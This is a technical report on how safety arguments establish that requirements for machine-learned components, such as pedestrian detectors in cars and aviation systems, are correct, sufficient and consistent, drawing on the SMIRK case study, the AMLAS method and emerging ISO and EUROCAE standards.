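# Correctness, sufficiency and consistency of requirements in safety arguments for AI systems

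## Safety arguments, requirements and learned components

A safety argument is a structured chain of claims, assumptions and evidence with which the makers of a system try to show that it is acceptably safe. The argument and its evidence together form a safety case, which certification authorities and independent assessors review in many industries. The argument depends mostly on requirements. Engineers identify the ways a system could hurt someone, write down what it must do to prevent that, and break each requirement into more detailed ones until they can test each one on a single component. They then argue that because the components pass their tests, the system does what it must and is therefore acceptably safe.

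That reasoning holds only if the requirements are correct, sufficient and consistent. A requirement is correct if it states what is needed for safety in the real setting, in the right quantities. A set of requirements is sufficient if a system that meets all of them also meets the goal above them, provided the assumptions are true. A set is consistent if no requirement in it contradicts another. All three are harder to establish for a learned component, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

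### What a safety argument contains

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) summarises the 2019 definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, the international standard for the vocabulary of assurance arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within stated limits. An assurance argument is a reasoned, auditable artefact that supports a top-level claim. It includes systematic arguments, the evidence beneath them and explicit assumptions. A safety argument is an assurance argument whose top-level claim concerns safety.

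For a braking system, the top-level claim might be that the car brakes for pedestrians in time. Two sub-claims would be that the camera software recognises a pedestrian early enough and that the brakes respond quickly enough. A test report on the camera software would be evidence for the first sub-claim. An assumption would be that the camera lens is clean, because the argument relies on this without supporting it.

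Engineers often draw this structure. One widely used notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group now maintains it. In the group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle holds a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that links a goal to the goals below it. A circle refers to an item of evidence, and an oval marked "A" holds an assumption. Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads point to context and assumptions. No goal may support itself, even indirectly, so the diagram has no loops.

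An author who draws two sub-goals under a goal asserts that the truth of both is enough to establish the goal. The author asserts sufficiency in this way at every branch of the diagram, and drawing the branch does not check it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that the notation documents an argument but does not establish its truth.

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) explains that the individual steps in a safety argument usually do not amount to proof. For example, engineers might argue that part of an aircraft is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them. The conclusion follows only if the aircraft has no other mode of operation, which somebody has to judge. Rushby also worries that the people who make such judgements may be subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for what one already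 believes.

### Training, testing and operating conditions

In supervised learning, developers collect examples of the inputs that a component will receive and label each with the right answer. For a pedestrian detector, these are images with a box around every person. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs closely match the labels. The model also has to generalise, which means giving right answers for inputs that were not in the training data, so developers test it on labelled examples that they kept out of training.

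Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, puts the idea formally. Let $f$ be the model and $X$ the set of possible inputs. Write $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ for a quantity that is 1 when the model's answer to input $x$ is wrong and 0 when it is right, and $\Pr_X(x)$ for the probability that $x$ occurs in use. The model's probability of failure is then

$$\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x).$$

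Since the sum depends on how often each input occurs, a test score predicts performance on the road only if the test images resemble those the system will encounter there. A model that has stopped learning also gives the same answer to the same input every time, so if it gets an input wrong once, it will get that input wrong whenever it recurs.

Developers therefore have to state the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which they intend the system to work. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, with a full safety case for its learned component. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a car at no more than 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who stands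 still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The ODD describes the scene but not the format in which it reaches the model. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, adds the format, such as image size and resolution, to the definition of the inputs.

Requirements on detectors often use two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. In SMIRK's independent test, on images of people and objects up to 80 m away, the detector found the pedestrian in 151,976 images, missed the pedestrian in 210 and produced 330 false detections, for a recall of 99.9% and a precision of 99.8%. SMIRK also has a filter that rejects camera input unlike the training data. With the filter on, false detections fell to 23 and misses rose to 2,972,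 so precision came close to 100% and recall dropped to 98.0%. Making a detector more cautious tends to raise precision and lower recall, and the people who set its thresholds decide the balance between the two.

### One requirement from hazard to test

Borg and colleagues built their safety case using the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York. The safety case starts with two hazards, which representatives of the project's partner organisations identified at a workshop: the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, or it brakes when it should not, which they call ghost braking. They judged a missed pedestrian to be very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. That rating relies on the driver being attentive. They judged ghost braking to be severe and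 hardly controllable.

The team wrote the system goal from the hazards: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. People also decide how much risk may remain once the system meets such a goal. Hawkins and colleagues treat this decision as an input to their method, supplied by domain experts or regulations, and suggest using the performance of an existing system, accepted standards or the views of stakeholders as a guide.

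The team then allocated part of the goal to the pedestrian recognition component, which must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios in which the radar estimates a time to collision below four seconds. The team took the four-second threshold from the architecture of an earlier system and checked it against braking distances at different speeds. The York method explicitly assumes at this step that the allocated requirements are correct because, according to Hawkins and colleagues, the proof belongs in the safety case for the whole vehicle. SMIRK has no such wider case, and the team points to the hazard analysis instead. The argument for the learned component therefore assumes that the allocated requirement is correct and does not examine whether it is.

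"Identify pedestrians" is too vague to test, so Borg and colleagues derived numerical requirements from it. The component must identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 m. The 93% comes from a worked example in the York guidance. They checked it in a feasibility analysis and again in system tests, but in their published rationale they do not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions.

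The derived requirements do not cover everything that the allocated requirement covers, which can be shown by arithmetic, without a simulator. A car at 70 km/h and a pedestrian running towards it at almost 15 km/h approach each other at about 23.6 m/s, so the four-second limit takes effect when they are 94 m apart. Between 94 m and 80 m, the allocated requirement applies but the derived 93% requirement does not. Performance falls beyond 80 m, where SMIRK missed the child in 24% of the test images that showed one. Within this ODD the gap probably does little harm, since more than three seconds remain at 80 m.

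Under the data requirements, the images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 m, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h, and from every angle at which the camera can capture an upright person. The labelled box around a person may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the tightest box that fits. The requirements cover only upright people because the team did not design SMIRK for people sitting or lying on the road. The simulator also limits the data, because its catalogue of human figures contains no girls or female road workers.

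Even the lowest-level test requires judgement, because testers must decide how closely the box drawn by the detector has to match the true box. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. After some discussion, the team chose 0.5 as the minimum for a correct detection. With that threshold and the filter on, the component scored 94.4% against the required 93% and missed 3.2% against the permitted 7%. For tests of the whole braking system, the team reduced 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position and speed to 25 scenarios, chosen to cover the values in pairs.

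A numerical target can also come from a stated level of risk. Pai describes an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The safety assessment rates loss of the warning as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, assigns a probability of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight to the failure to confirm signs. The assessors assume two signs in an average four-hour flight and so halve this, which leaves the learned component $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. Unlike SMIRK's 93%, this figure can be traced to a stated level of risk, but it relies on judgement at least as much. The minor rating depends on pilots looking out for the signs themselves, and assuming four signs per flight would halve the allowance again. The allowance must still be converted into a performance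 figure for the model, and Pai finds that current aviation guidance does not explain how to do this.

### When the test passes and the requirement is at fault

Tests check whether a system meets a requirement, so they give no reason to think the requirement is right, no matter how many the system passes. Rushby reported in 2015 that some serious aeroplane incidents had been traced to faulty requirements for systems that software implements, but none to faulty software. Part of the problem is what Burton and Herd discuss as the semantic gap, the difference between what designers intend and what they specify.

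SMIRK's test results show that one of its requirements was too weak. In the 25 scenarios with pedestrians, the test passed if the system began to brake. The system passed every time, but in two scenarios the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 m/s to 3.11 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s before impact. Borg and colleagues mention the short distance but don't otherwise explain the collision. But if the car had braked immediately at 8 m/s², a plausible figure for a dry road, it would have slowed to about 3.4 m/s before hitting a pedestrian running towards it at 3 m/s. Something else seems to have gone wrong in that run, and testers who check only whether braking began would have no reason to investigate it.

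The 93% requirement has a different fault. Its score depends partly on how many empty images the testers happened to include, which has nothing to do with danger to pedestrians. The team divided the number of correct detections by the number of all images within 80 m, including those with no pedestrian in them. Adding SMIRK's hits and misses shows that 152,186 of the 158,066 images contained a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored 96.3%. If half the images had been empty, it would have scored 50% and failed. The fault did no harm here, because recall was 98.0%.

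Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet, even when a system passes the tests for both. Without the filter, SMIRK's detector had a miss rate of 0.18% within 50 m, but its false detections came to 0.21% of images within 80 m, above the permitted 0.1%. The filter reduced false detections to 0.015% but raised the miss rate to 3.2%. SMIRK passes both tests with the filter because the permitted miss rate is as high as 7%. If the team had set it at 1%, neither version would have passed both tests, because the detector alone had too many false detections and the filtered version missed too much.

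## What correctness, sufficiency and consistency mean

Two of SMIRK's faults show why the three attributes need separate definitions. One was a gap between its derived and allocated requirements, which a longer detection distance would have closed. The other was a braking test that the car could pass and still hit the pedestrian, which extra runs would not have fixed.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on requirements engineering in the 1990s, drew distinctions that let us tell such faults apart. They distinguished between what engineers assume about the world, what they require of the system they are building, and what they want to be true as a result.

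### Assumptions, requirements and goals

$D$ denotes the domain assumptions, which are statements the argument relies on about the world or the rest of the system. $S$ denotes the derived requirements, and $G$ denotes the goal above them.

The requirements are sufficient if $D$ and $S$ together entail $G$, written $D, S \models G$, which means that $G$ is true in every situation in which all of $D$ and $S$ are true. The requirements are consistent if there is at least one situation in which all of $D$ and $S$ are true. A requirement can therefore be inconsistent with an assumption as well as with another requirement.

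In principle, an engineer can settle both questions from the documents alone. Correctness, however, requires comparing the documents with the world. $D$ has to be true where the system will operate, $S$ has to state what safety needs there, and $G$ has to describe what acceptable safety is. Logic alone cannot establish any of this, because a proof assumes $D$ is true and derives $G$ only as written.

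*Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) reproduces an example of Jackson's in which a developer makes a wrong assumption about how people behave. A zoo buys a turnstile that takes two coins per visitor, and the software must keep out anyone who has not paid and admit anyone who has. A developer would expect events in the order coin, coin, pass, and could write software that enforces that order. But when the zoo is crowded or about to close, an impatient visitor may insert a coin before the person ahead has gone through, and the software might then take the money and keep the barrier shut. The developer's reasoning from assumption to goal was sound, but the assumption was wrong, and only watching visitors would have exposed the mistake.

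An assumption that is true in one place may also not hold everywhere. Hawkins and colleagues mention learned components that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. The predictions are highly sensitive to hospitals' criteria for admitting patients to intensive care, which change with demand. A requirement that was correct in one hospital may therefore be wrong in another, or in the same hospital a month later.

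Whether a statement is an assumption or a requirement depends on who is responsible for it. The strength of a car's brakes is an assumption for the team that builds the camera software and a requirement for the brake supplier. If the two teams write down different figures, each team's requirements can be sufficient and consistent while the requirements for the whole car are not.

### A braking example

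Take a car that must stop for obstacles, and suppose its engineers have written down the following.

- $D_1$: the car travels at no more than 20 m/s (72 km/h).
- $D_2$: with the brakes fully on, the car slows by at least 5 m/s².
- $D_3$: obstacles stand still, and the camera has a clear view of them from more than 50 m away.
- $S_1$: the camera component reports every obstacle by the time the car is 50 m from it.
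- $S_2$: the brakes are fully on within 0.5 s of the report.
- $G$: the car stops before it hits an obstacle.

A car at speed $v$, with delay $t$ and braking $a$, needs a distance of

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 + 40 = 50 \text{ m}.$$

The requirements are just sufficient, with no margin at all.

If $S_1$ is changed to 45 m, the car covers 10 m before the brakes are on, has 35 m left to brake in, and reaches the obstacle at 7.1 m/s, or about 25 km/h. This one case shows that $D$ and $S$ no longer entail $G$. However, 45 m would be enough if the car never exceeded 18.8 m/s, or if the brakes came on within 0.25 s. Sufficiency is a property of the whole set of requirements together with its assumptions, so reviewers cannot establish it by approving requirements one at a time.

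If the detection distance is 50 m again but rain limits the car's deceleration to 4 m/s², the car needs 60 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s, faster than in the 45 m case. The requirements are still sufficient in the formal sense, because $D$ and $S$ entail $G$ as before. But $D_2$ is false on this road, and a reviewer who checked every step of the deduction would find no error in it. The engineers could raise the detection distance to 60 m or restrict the operational design domain to dry roads, but the restriction would add a requirement that someone or something detect when the road is wet.

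Suppose next that the engineers want to prevent ghost braking, so they add a requirement $S_3$ that the brakes stay off until the component has tracked the object for 1 s after first reporting it. When an obstacle appears, this conflicts with $S_2$, which requires the brakes to be fully on within 0.5 s of the first report. On a road where no obstacle ever appears, both requirements are true. A formal check could therefore find them consistent unless the engineers also write down the assumption that obstacles sometimes appear, which is easy to overlook.

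Starting the 0.5 s in $S_2$ when the component has finished tracking removes the contradiction, but it also lengthens the total delay to 1.5 s. The car now needs 70 m to stop, so the 50 m in $S_1$ is no longer sufficient. A car that meets all the revised requirements can still hit an obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h), which is much worse than any of the earlier cases.

Finally, suppose that a glossary defines "obstacle" as "person on a crossing". The original requirements are still sufficient and consistent, and the car can pass every test derived from them. But a person who crosses the road 30 m further along is not an obstacle by this definition, so the car can hit them without violating $G$. The requirements and the goal are both incorrect, but they match because they use the same definition. One example in the York guidance uses a slightly wider phrase, pedestrians "on or close to the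 crossing", which helps, but two engineers could still disagree about what counts as close.

Requirements can also be hard to meet without being inconsistent. Neither version of SMIRK's detector would have met a 1% limit on misses, but the requirements would still have been consistent, because a better detector could have met them.

### What a contradictory set proves

Sufficiency is useless without consistency, because a contradictory set of statements entails every goal. Suppose that $D$ and $S$ together contain both a statement $P$ and its denial. Since $P$ is true, "$P$ or $G$" is true. But $P$ is also false, so $G$ must be true. The engineers have now proved that the car stops in time without using any facts about the car, and they could prove in the same way that it hits every obstacle it meets.

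The definition of entailment leads to the same result. $D$ and $S$ fail to entail $G$ only if there is a situation in which they are all true and $G$ is false. If $D$ and $S$ are together contradictory, they are never all true, so there is no counterexample. An engineer who checks only whether the requirements are sufficient will then conclude that they are.

Adding a requirement only removes situations in which the goal might have failed, so it cannot make a sufficient set insufficient, but it can make the set inconsistent. Weakening or deleting a requirement works the other way round, which is why the car lost its 50 m when $S_2$ was repaired. A team that adds a rule after every failed test is therefore moving towards contradiction, and its sufficiency checks will keep succeeding even if the rules come to contradict each other. The team has to check consistency separately, which solver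 software can partly automate.

However, consistency is a weak condition, because it requires only one situation in which all the statements are true, perhaps an empty road. A usable set of requirements must be realisable, meaning that some system can meet all of them however the environment behaves within the permitted limits.

### When requirements hold only most of the time

No learned detector reports every obstacle, so $S_1$ as written is false of any real car. The logical definitions are still useful because they lead to a bound on probabilities. If $D$ and $S$ entail $G$, then whenever $G$ fails, the system must have violated at least one requirement or at least one assumption must have been false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Hence

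$$\Pr(\text{not } G) \;\le\; \sum_i \Pr(\text{not } S_i) + \Pr(\text{not } D).$$

This holds even if the failures are not independent. The probabilities must all refer to the same thing, such as one encounter with an obstacle, because a rate per encounter cannot be added directly to a rate per hour.

Suppose the detector is late in one encounter in 10,000, the brakes are late in one in 100,000, and the road is too slippery for $D_2$ in one in 100. The bound is 1.011%, nearly all of it from the road. If the detector were late one-tenth as often, the bound would fall only to 1.002%. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, because it counts every encounter on a slippery road as a collision, including those at walking pace. But it shows where further work would be worthwhile, and a team responsible only for the detector might never see the figure for the road.

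That last term is also the hardest to quantify. Weather records can show how often a road is wet, but not how likely it is that the engineers misjudged the grip of a worn tyre or forgot an assumption. Any figure for such errors expresses someone's confidence rather than a measured frequency.

This form makes it possible, in principle, to detect an inconsistent set of requirements. If the requirements contradict each other whenever an obstacle appears, the car violates at least one of them in every encounter, so the probabilities on the right must add up to 1 or more. Testing the requirements separately can hide this. The camera team might confirm the 1 s tracking rule on recorded video, and the brake supplier might confirm the 0.5 s delay with an artificial signal. Both would report almost no violations, and the sum would be far below 1, which is impossible for the assembled car.

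The bound does not account for an incorrect goal. The chance that the car injures someone is at most the chance that $G$ fails plus the chance of an injury while $G$ holds. An injury to the person who crosses away from the crossing falls under the second term, and engineers cannot estimate that term with tests derived from $S$ or $G$.

### Enough requirements and enough evidence

"Sufficient" has two meanings in safety engineering that are easy to confuse. Requirements are sufficient if meeting them would secure the goal, whereas evidence is sufficient if it gives good enough reason to believe that the system meets them. A million flawless tests of the 45 m requirement would be excellent evidence that the system meets it, but the requirement would still be insufficient. Twenty test images would be poor evidence that the system meets the 50 m requirement.

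Hawkins and Kelly apply "sufficiency" to evidence in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*. They wrote for large defence projects in which many suppliers contribute software to one platform, such as a ship or an aircraft. Each supplier gives a risk argument, explaining how its software could contribute to the platform's hazards and how it controls those contributions. It also gives a confidence argument, explaining why the risk argument should be believed.

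The risk argument is based on five principles. The supplier must show that the safety requirements validly address the hazards, that the software satisfies those requirements, and that each more detailed set of requirements preserves them. The supplier must also show that it has assessed hazardous failures and that development has not introduced dangerous errors. A later version from York has four principles plus one about confidence, so engineers call it "4+1".

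The validity principle mainly covers what this report calls correctness, and the principle about breaking requirements down applies sufficiency at every level. None of the five principles mentions consistency by name, but a contradictory set of requirements would still fail the satisfaction principle if the supplier has to show that a single build meets all of them, because no software can.

Hawkins and Kelly also define how much confidence each principle needs at four levels of criticality. At the highest level, they demand "absolute assurance", with no uncertainty that the software will always meet its requirements. At the lowest, they allow doubt about whether the software might violate its requirements, as long as no violations are expected in normal operation. They set such criteria for every principle except validity, probably because suppliers receive the list of hazards, and of their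 software's contributions to them, from platform-level analysis. This still leaves the framework without a graded standard of confidence that the requirements are right.

### The wording of the standards

ISO 26262 is the international standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Part 8 lists the properties that safety requirements should have. A set of requirements must be complete (this section uses the term "sufficient"), which means that the requirements at one level fully implement those at the level above. The set must also be externally consistent, so that no two requirements contradict each other. Each requirement must be internally consistent, which means that it does not contradict itself.

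ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts and extends that standard for AI in vehicles. According to Hawkins, one of its objectives is that the requirements on the AI system form a "complete and consistent" set and that meeting them is enough to make the AI safe. Developers must trace each refined requirement to its origin, such as an allocated requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario. They must also justify why the refined requirements are "reasonable" for ensuring that the allocated ones are met or for preventing or mitigating known weaknesses.

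The objective is close to the formal definition, but developers have to show much less to meet it. Tracing only shows where a requirement came from, and even the faulty 45 m requirement can be traced to the goal of stopping in time. Whoever reviews the justification decides whether it is "reasonable". ISO's stated reason is that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and the technology is changing too quickly, for one document to prescribe in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptably low. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that the risk is low enough.

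Aviation has used DO-178C for airborne software since 2011. Reviewers who apply it check that the software requirements are accurate, consistent and compliant with the system requirements. The standard uses "derived requirement" differently from this report, to mean a requirement that does not trace directly to anything at the level above. Engineers must pass these requirements back to the people responsible for system safety, because no higher-level requirement justifies them.

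Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that DO-178C and its companion standards assume that someone has explicitly specified how the system should behave. A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and SAE International is therefore drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for learned components. By their account, the draft says developers must validate that a learned component's requirements and architecture are "correct, complete, and suitable for their intended purpose". A separate process, verification, checks that the component meets those requirements.

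The draft thus names correctness explicitly, but the committee has also used the word in another sense. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a 2025 meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls a deployed model either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. That is true only if the thresholds are right, since a model can pass at 45 m, and so be "correct" in this sense, while the car still hits the obstacle. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA finds too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to define requirements for each system on matters such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how fully the data cover the valid inputs.

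This wording for learned components is not settled yet. ISO lists its 2024 specification as due for revision. In March 2026 it abandoned one proposal for a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), and on 7 October 2026 it registered two new projects for a full International Standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts are meant to add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. DIN, the German standards body, also lists two companion projects that began in June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026).

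The aviation standard is further along but late. The first SAE ballot, in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service, and it will exclude aviation's two most demanding assurance levels, A and B. The delay matters to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which wants the standard in time to support its own AI rules. Those rules are also unfinished. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and the agency has yet to respond to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

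### Who answers for the allocated requirement

SMIRK's team followed AMLAS, the York method, which has six stages. Developers first decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. They then restate those requirements in terms that suit machine learning, specify and collect the data, train the model, verify it on inputs that were not in the training data, and finally integrate it into the system and test it there. Each stage produces a fragment of argument, and together the fragments make up the component's safety case. After a bad result at one stage, the team can return to any earlier stage, including the one that set the requirements.

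*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's second stage as translating the allocated requirements and demonstrating that the two versions are equivalent. This is stricter than sufficiency, because equivalent requirements entail each other. In one example from the 2021 guidance, the derived requirement is not even sufficient on its own. The allocated requirement is that, when the car is 50 m from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The derived requirement is that every box the detector draws may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector could meet this by drawing no boxes, or by drawing boxes of the right size in the wrong place. The guidance offers the derived requirement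 only as an illustration, and other requirements, such as a figure for accuracy, would have to supply the rest. But a reviewer can see the gap only by considering the whole set at once.

The second stage covers the step from allocated to derived requirements. Hawkins and colleagues assume that the allocated requirements are correct and leave that assumption to be justified in the safety case for the whole system.

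A finished AMLAS safety case therefore has a conditional conclusion, that the component does what the system needs if somebody else has correctly identified those needs. In the notation above, the correctness of the allocated requirements is now part of $D$. Testing on more images reduces the terms for $S$ in the probability bound but does not change the term for the correctness of these requirements.

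This division of work makes sense because a team that trains detectors has neither the information nor the authority to decide how many missed pedestrians are tolerable. That number depends on the brakes, the driver, the other sensors and the traffic. The car and aviation documents divide the work in much the same way. Hazard and risk analysis are beyond the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, and under the draft ED-324 the system's engineers still carry out their usual hazard assessment first.

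The system's engineers need to know how the component fails. Hawkins and colleagues require the system's safety analysis to identify the specific ways in which the component's output could contribute to a hazard, but for a learned component, the team often discovers these only by training and testing it. The component's developers therefore have to pass information back to the system's engineers. ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to report if the component does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them for only some of its possible inputs. This duty is useful, but it does not cover a component that fully meets a wrong requirement.

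In that case the mistake may not be found until the team tests the assembled system, or later. Ladkin and Sieker cite a rule of thumb that an error costs five to ten times as much to correct for every stage of development in which it goes unnoticed. They warn that the factor cannot be exact, since it depends on how many stages one counts, but they have little doubt that errors found later cost more to correct.

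## Why learned components make the attributes hard to establish

In conventional software, engineers refine a requirement until a programmer can implement it without making further decisions about safety. For a learned component, refinement stops earlier because nobody can write down the remaining steps, which are left to training. If an error arises during training, a reviewer may find no sign of it in the documents.

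Salay and Czarnecki point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) that ISO 26262 assumes complete safety requirements for every component, so that engineers can verify each refinement against its specification. They ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Developers use machine learning for perception partly because such tasks are so hard to specify, which means these components lack the complete requirements that the standard assumes.

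### What counts as a pedestrian

Burton and Herd trace the semantic gap to three causes: the environment is complex and unpredictable, the system and its interactions with people and other machines are too, and decisions pass from people to a system that lacks their understanding of the context. A driving instructor who tells a pupil to watch out for pedestrians does not have to mention children on scooters or people lying in the road. The instruction is incomplete, but it works because the pupil knows what it is for.

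A camera image is a grid of numbers, and Burton and Herd describe "pedestrian" as an emergent phenomenon at that level, meaning that the concept cannot easily be deduced from the pixel values. When a person walks from sunlight into shade, nearly all the pixel values that depict them change, but a life-size photograph of a person on a bus shelter may produce almost the same values as a person standing there. Nobody knows how to write a rule about pixel values that reliably ignores the first difference and detects the second.

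Engineers can write the rule in words instead, but it needs a lot of refinement. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists what "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden the person may be, and how many consecutive misses the system can tolerate before it acts unsafely. Braking calculations can settle the distance and the number of misses. They can't settle what counts as a pedestrian, which is a question of meaning, and any definition will have awkward cases, such as someone on a skateboard or halfway out of a parked car.

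### Training data as requirements

Conventional safety-related software has two levels of requirement. High-level requirements state what the design must do, and low-level requirements specify how to implement it, often with formulae or pseudo-code. A learned component has no low-level requirements for its behaviour. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) argues that the training data determines the detailed behaviour instead, and so treats that data as an abstract form of low-level requirements.

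It follows that someone should check the data as carefully as reviewers check low-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore take seven properties that DO-178C demands of those requirements and convert them into nine areas where developers need confidence in the data. The data must

- relate to the intent of the high-level requirement;
- contain no bias;
- be sufficient;
- be correct in both form and meaning;
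- cover abnormal conditions as well as normal ones;
- be consistent with itself;
- conform to standards;
- be compatible with the computer on which the component will run; and
- be verifiable.

They match each of the seven properties to at least one of the nine areas, which shows that they dropped nothing from the aviation list. They acknowledge that the nine areas may not be enough.

In a fictional example, an uncrewed aircraft must detect when it has landed on unprepared ground. A switch on the wheels would not work there, so a neural network uses acceleration, height and airspeed to classify the aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The developers record landings in a light aircraft and use a generative tool to produce more examples. The recordings cover only the weather the crew met, and the tool can amplify that bias. Few crews, if any, will land with deliberately broken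 sensors, so the developers must also synthesise cases such as an altimeter that reads 100 ft while every other sensor indicates a landing.

Banks and Ashmore think it reasonable to cover the failure of one sensor input out of four, and unreasonable to cover the failure of three. In conventional software, the decision about how many simultaneous failures to cover would be a written safety requirement. Here it affects the network only through which examples are in a data file, and a later engineer who trims the file could reverse the decision without noticing.

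The written requirement and the dataset can also disagree, and the model learns from the dataset, not the requirement. Suppose a requirement counts people on skateboards as pedestrians, but the labelling instructions don't mention skateboarders, and the labellers draw boxes around only a few of them. The model will probably learn to treat most skateboarders as background. If the same people label the test images, it will also pass its test. People label inconsistently even with good instructions, as the experiments discussed later show. SMIRK had a milder version of this problem, since its requirements covered pedestrians in general but its simulator had no figures of girls. In such cases the reviewers read one version of $S$ and the model learned from another, so a proof that uses the reviewers' version does not apply to the component.

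Salay and Czarnecki reject the idea that a training set can replace a specification. A training set is necessarily incomplete and may not represent the possible inputs, whereas a specification can cover infinitely many cases. For example, "stop for any obstacle within 50 m" applies even to an obstacle nobody has ever photographed. The two positions are compatible. Training data shapes behaviour as low-level requirements do, which is a good reason to review it, but it does not specify what should happen outside the examples. Behaviour there also depends on the training algorithm and the structure of the model, as Banks and Ashmore accept.

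Judging the data is itself difficult. In their survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) note that many researchers want datasets to be correct, sufficient and consistent, but that these terms are subjective without a reference to compare the dataset with. They found only one framework that supplies one. It searches for the concepts that matter in a domain, with help from language-processing software, and checks how many appear in the dataset. This could reveal that a dataset has no skateboarders, but it would not detect skateboarders who had been labelled wrongly.

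Banks and Ashmore also assess machine learning against the 4+1 principles. They think current practice can arguably satisfy two of them, identifying safety requirements at system level and providing confidence in proportion to the risk. It falls short on the other three to varying degrees, because developers cannot write down a learned component's exact behaviour, verify it, or predict it well enough to identify every hazard it might introduce. Not being able to write the behaviour down matters most here, because it breaks the chain from allocated to derived requirements. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still describe gaps that must be closed before autonomous AI systems reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones, and they claim only that a combination of extensions to current methods "may go some way"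 towards closing them.

### Good averages and bad failures

Even with an agreed definition of a pedestrian and faithful labels, the derived requirements may not be enough to achieve the goal. Developers usually state them as averages over a test set, like SMIRK's limit of 7% on missed pedestrians. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and the car needs to detect a pedestrian in at least one of them. If a detector misses 7% of pedestrians and every miss is independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is $0.07^{10}$, or about three in a trillion. A detector that always misses the 7% of pedestrians who wear dark coats and always finds everyone else meets the same requirement, but the car would fail to detect seven pedestrians in every hundred for the whole second.

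Real detectors fall somewhere between the two, but successive images of the same person look alike, so misses tend to cluster. Burton therefore suggests limiting successive errors, or requiring errors to be spread equally across classes of input. The second requirement would catch the problem with dark coats only if someone had defined them as a class.

An average also gives every error equal weight. Shahbeigi and Hawkins observe that missing a speed-limit sign matters less on an empty motorway than on a busy one. They cite work by Berry showing that neither high nor low recall directly determines whether operation is safe. A detector that misses ten distant pedestrians on the pavement may be safer than one that misses a single person in front of the car.

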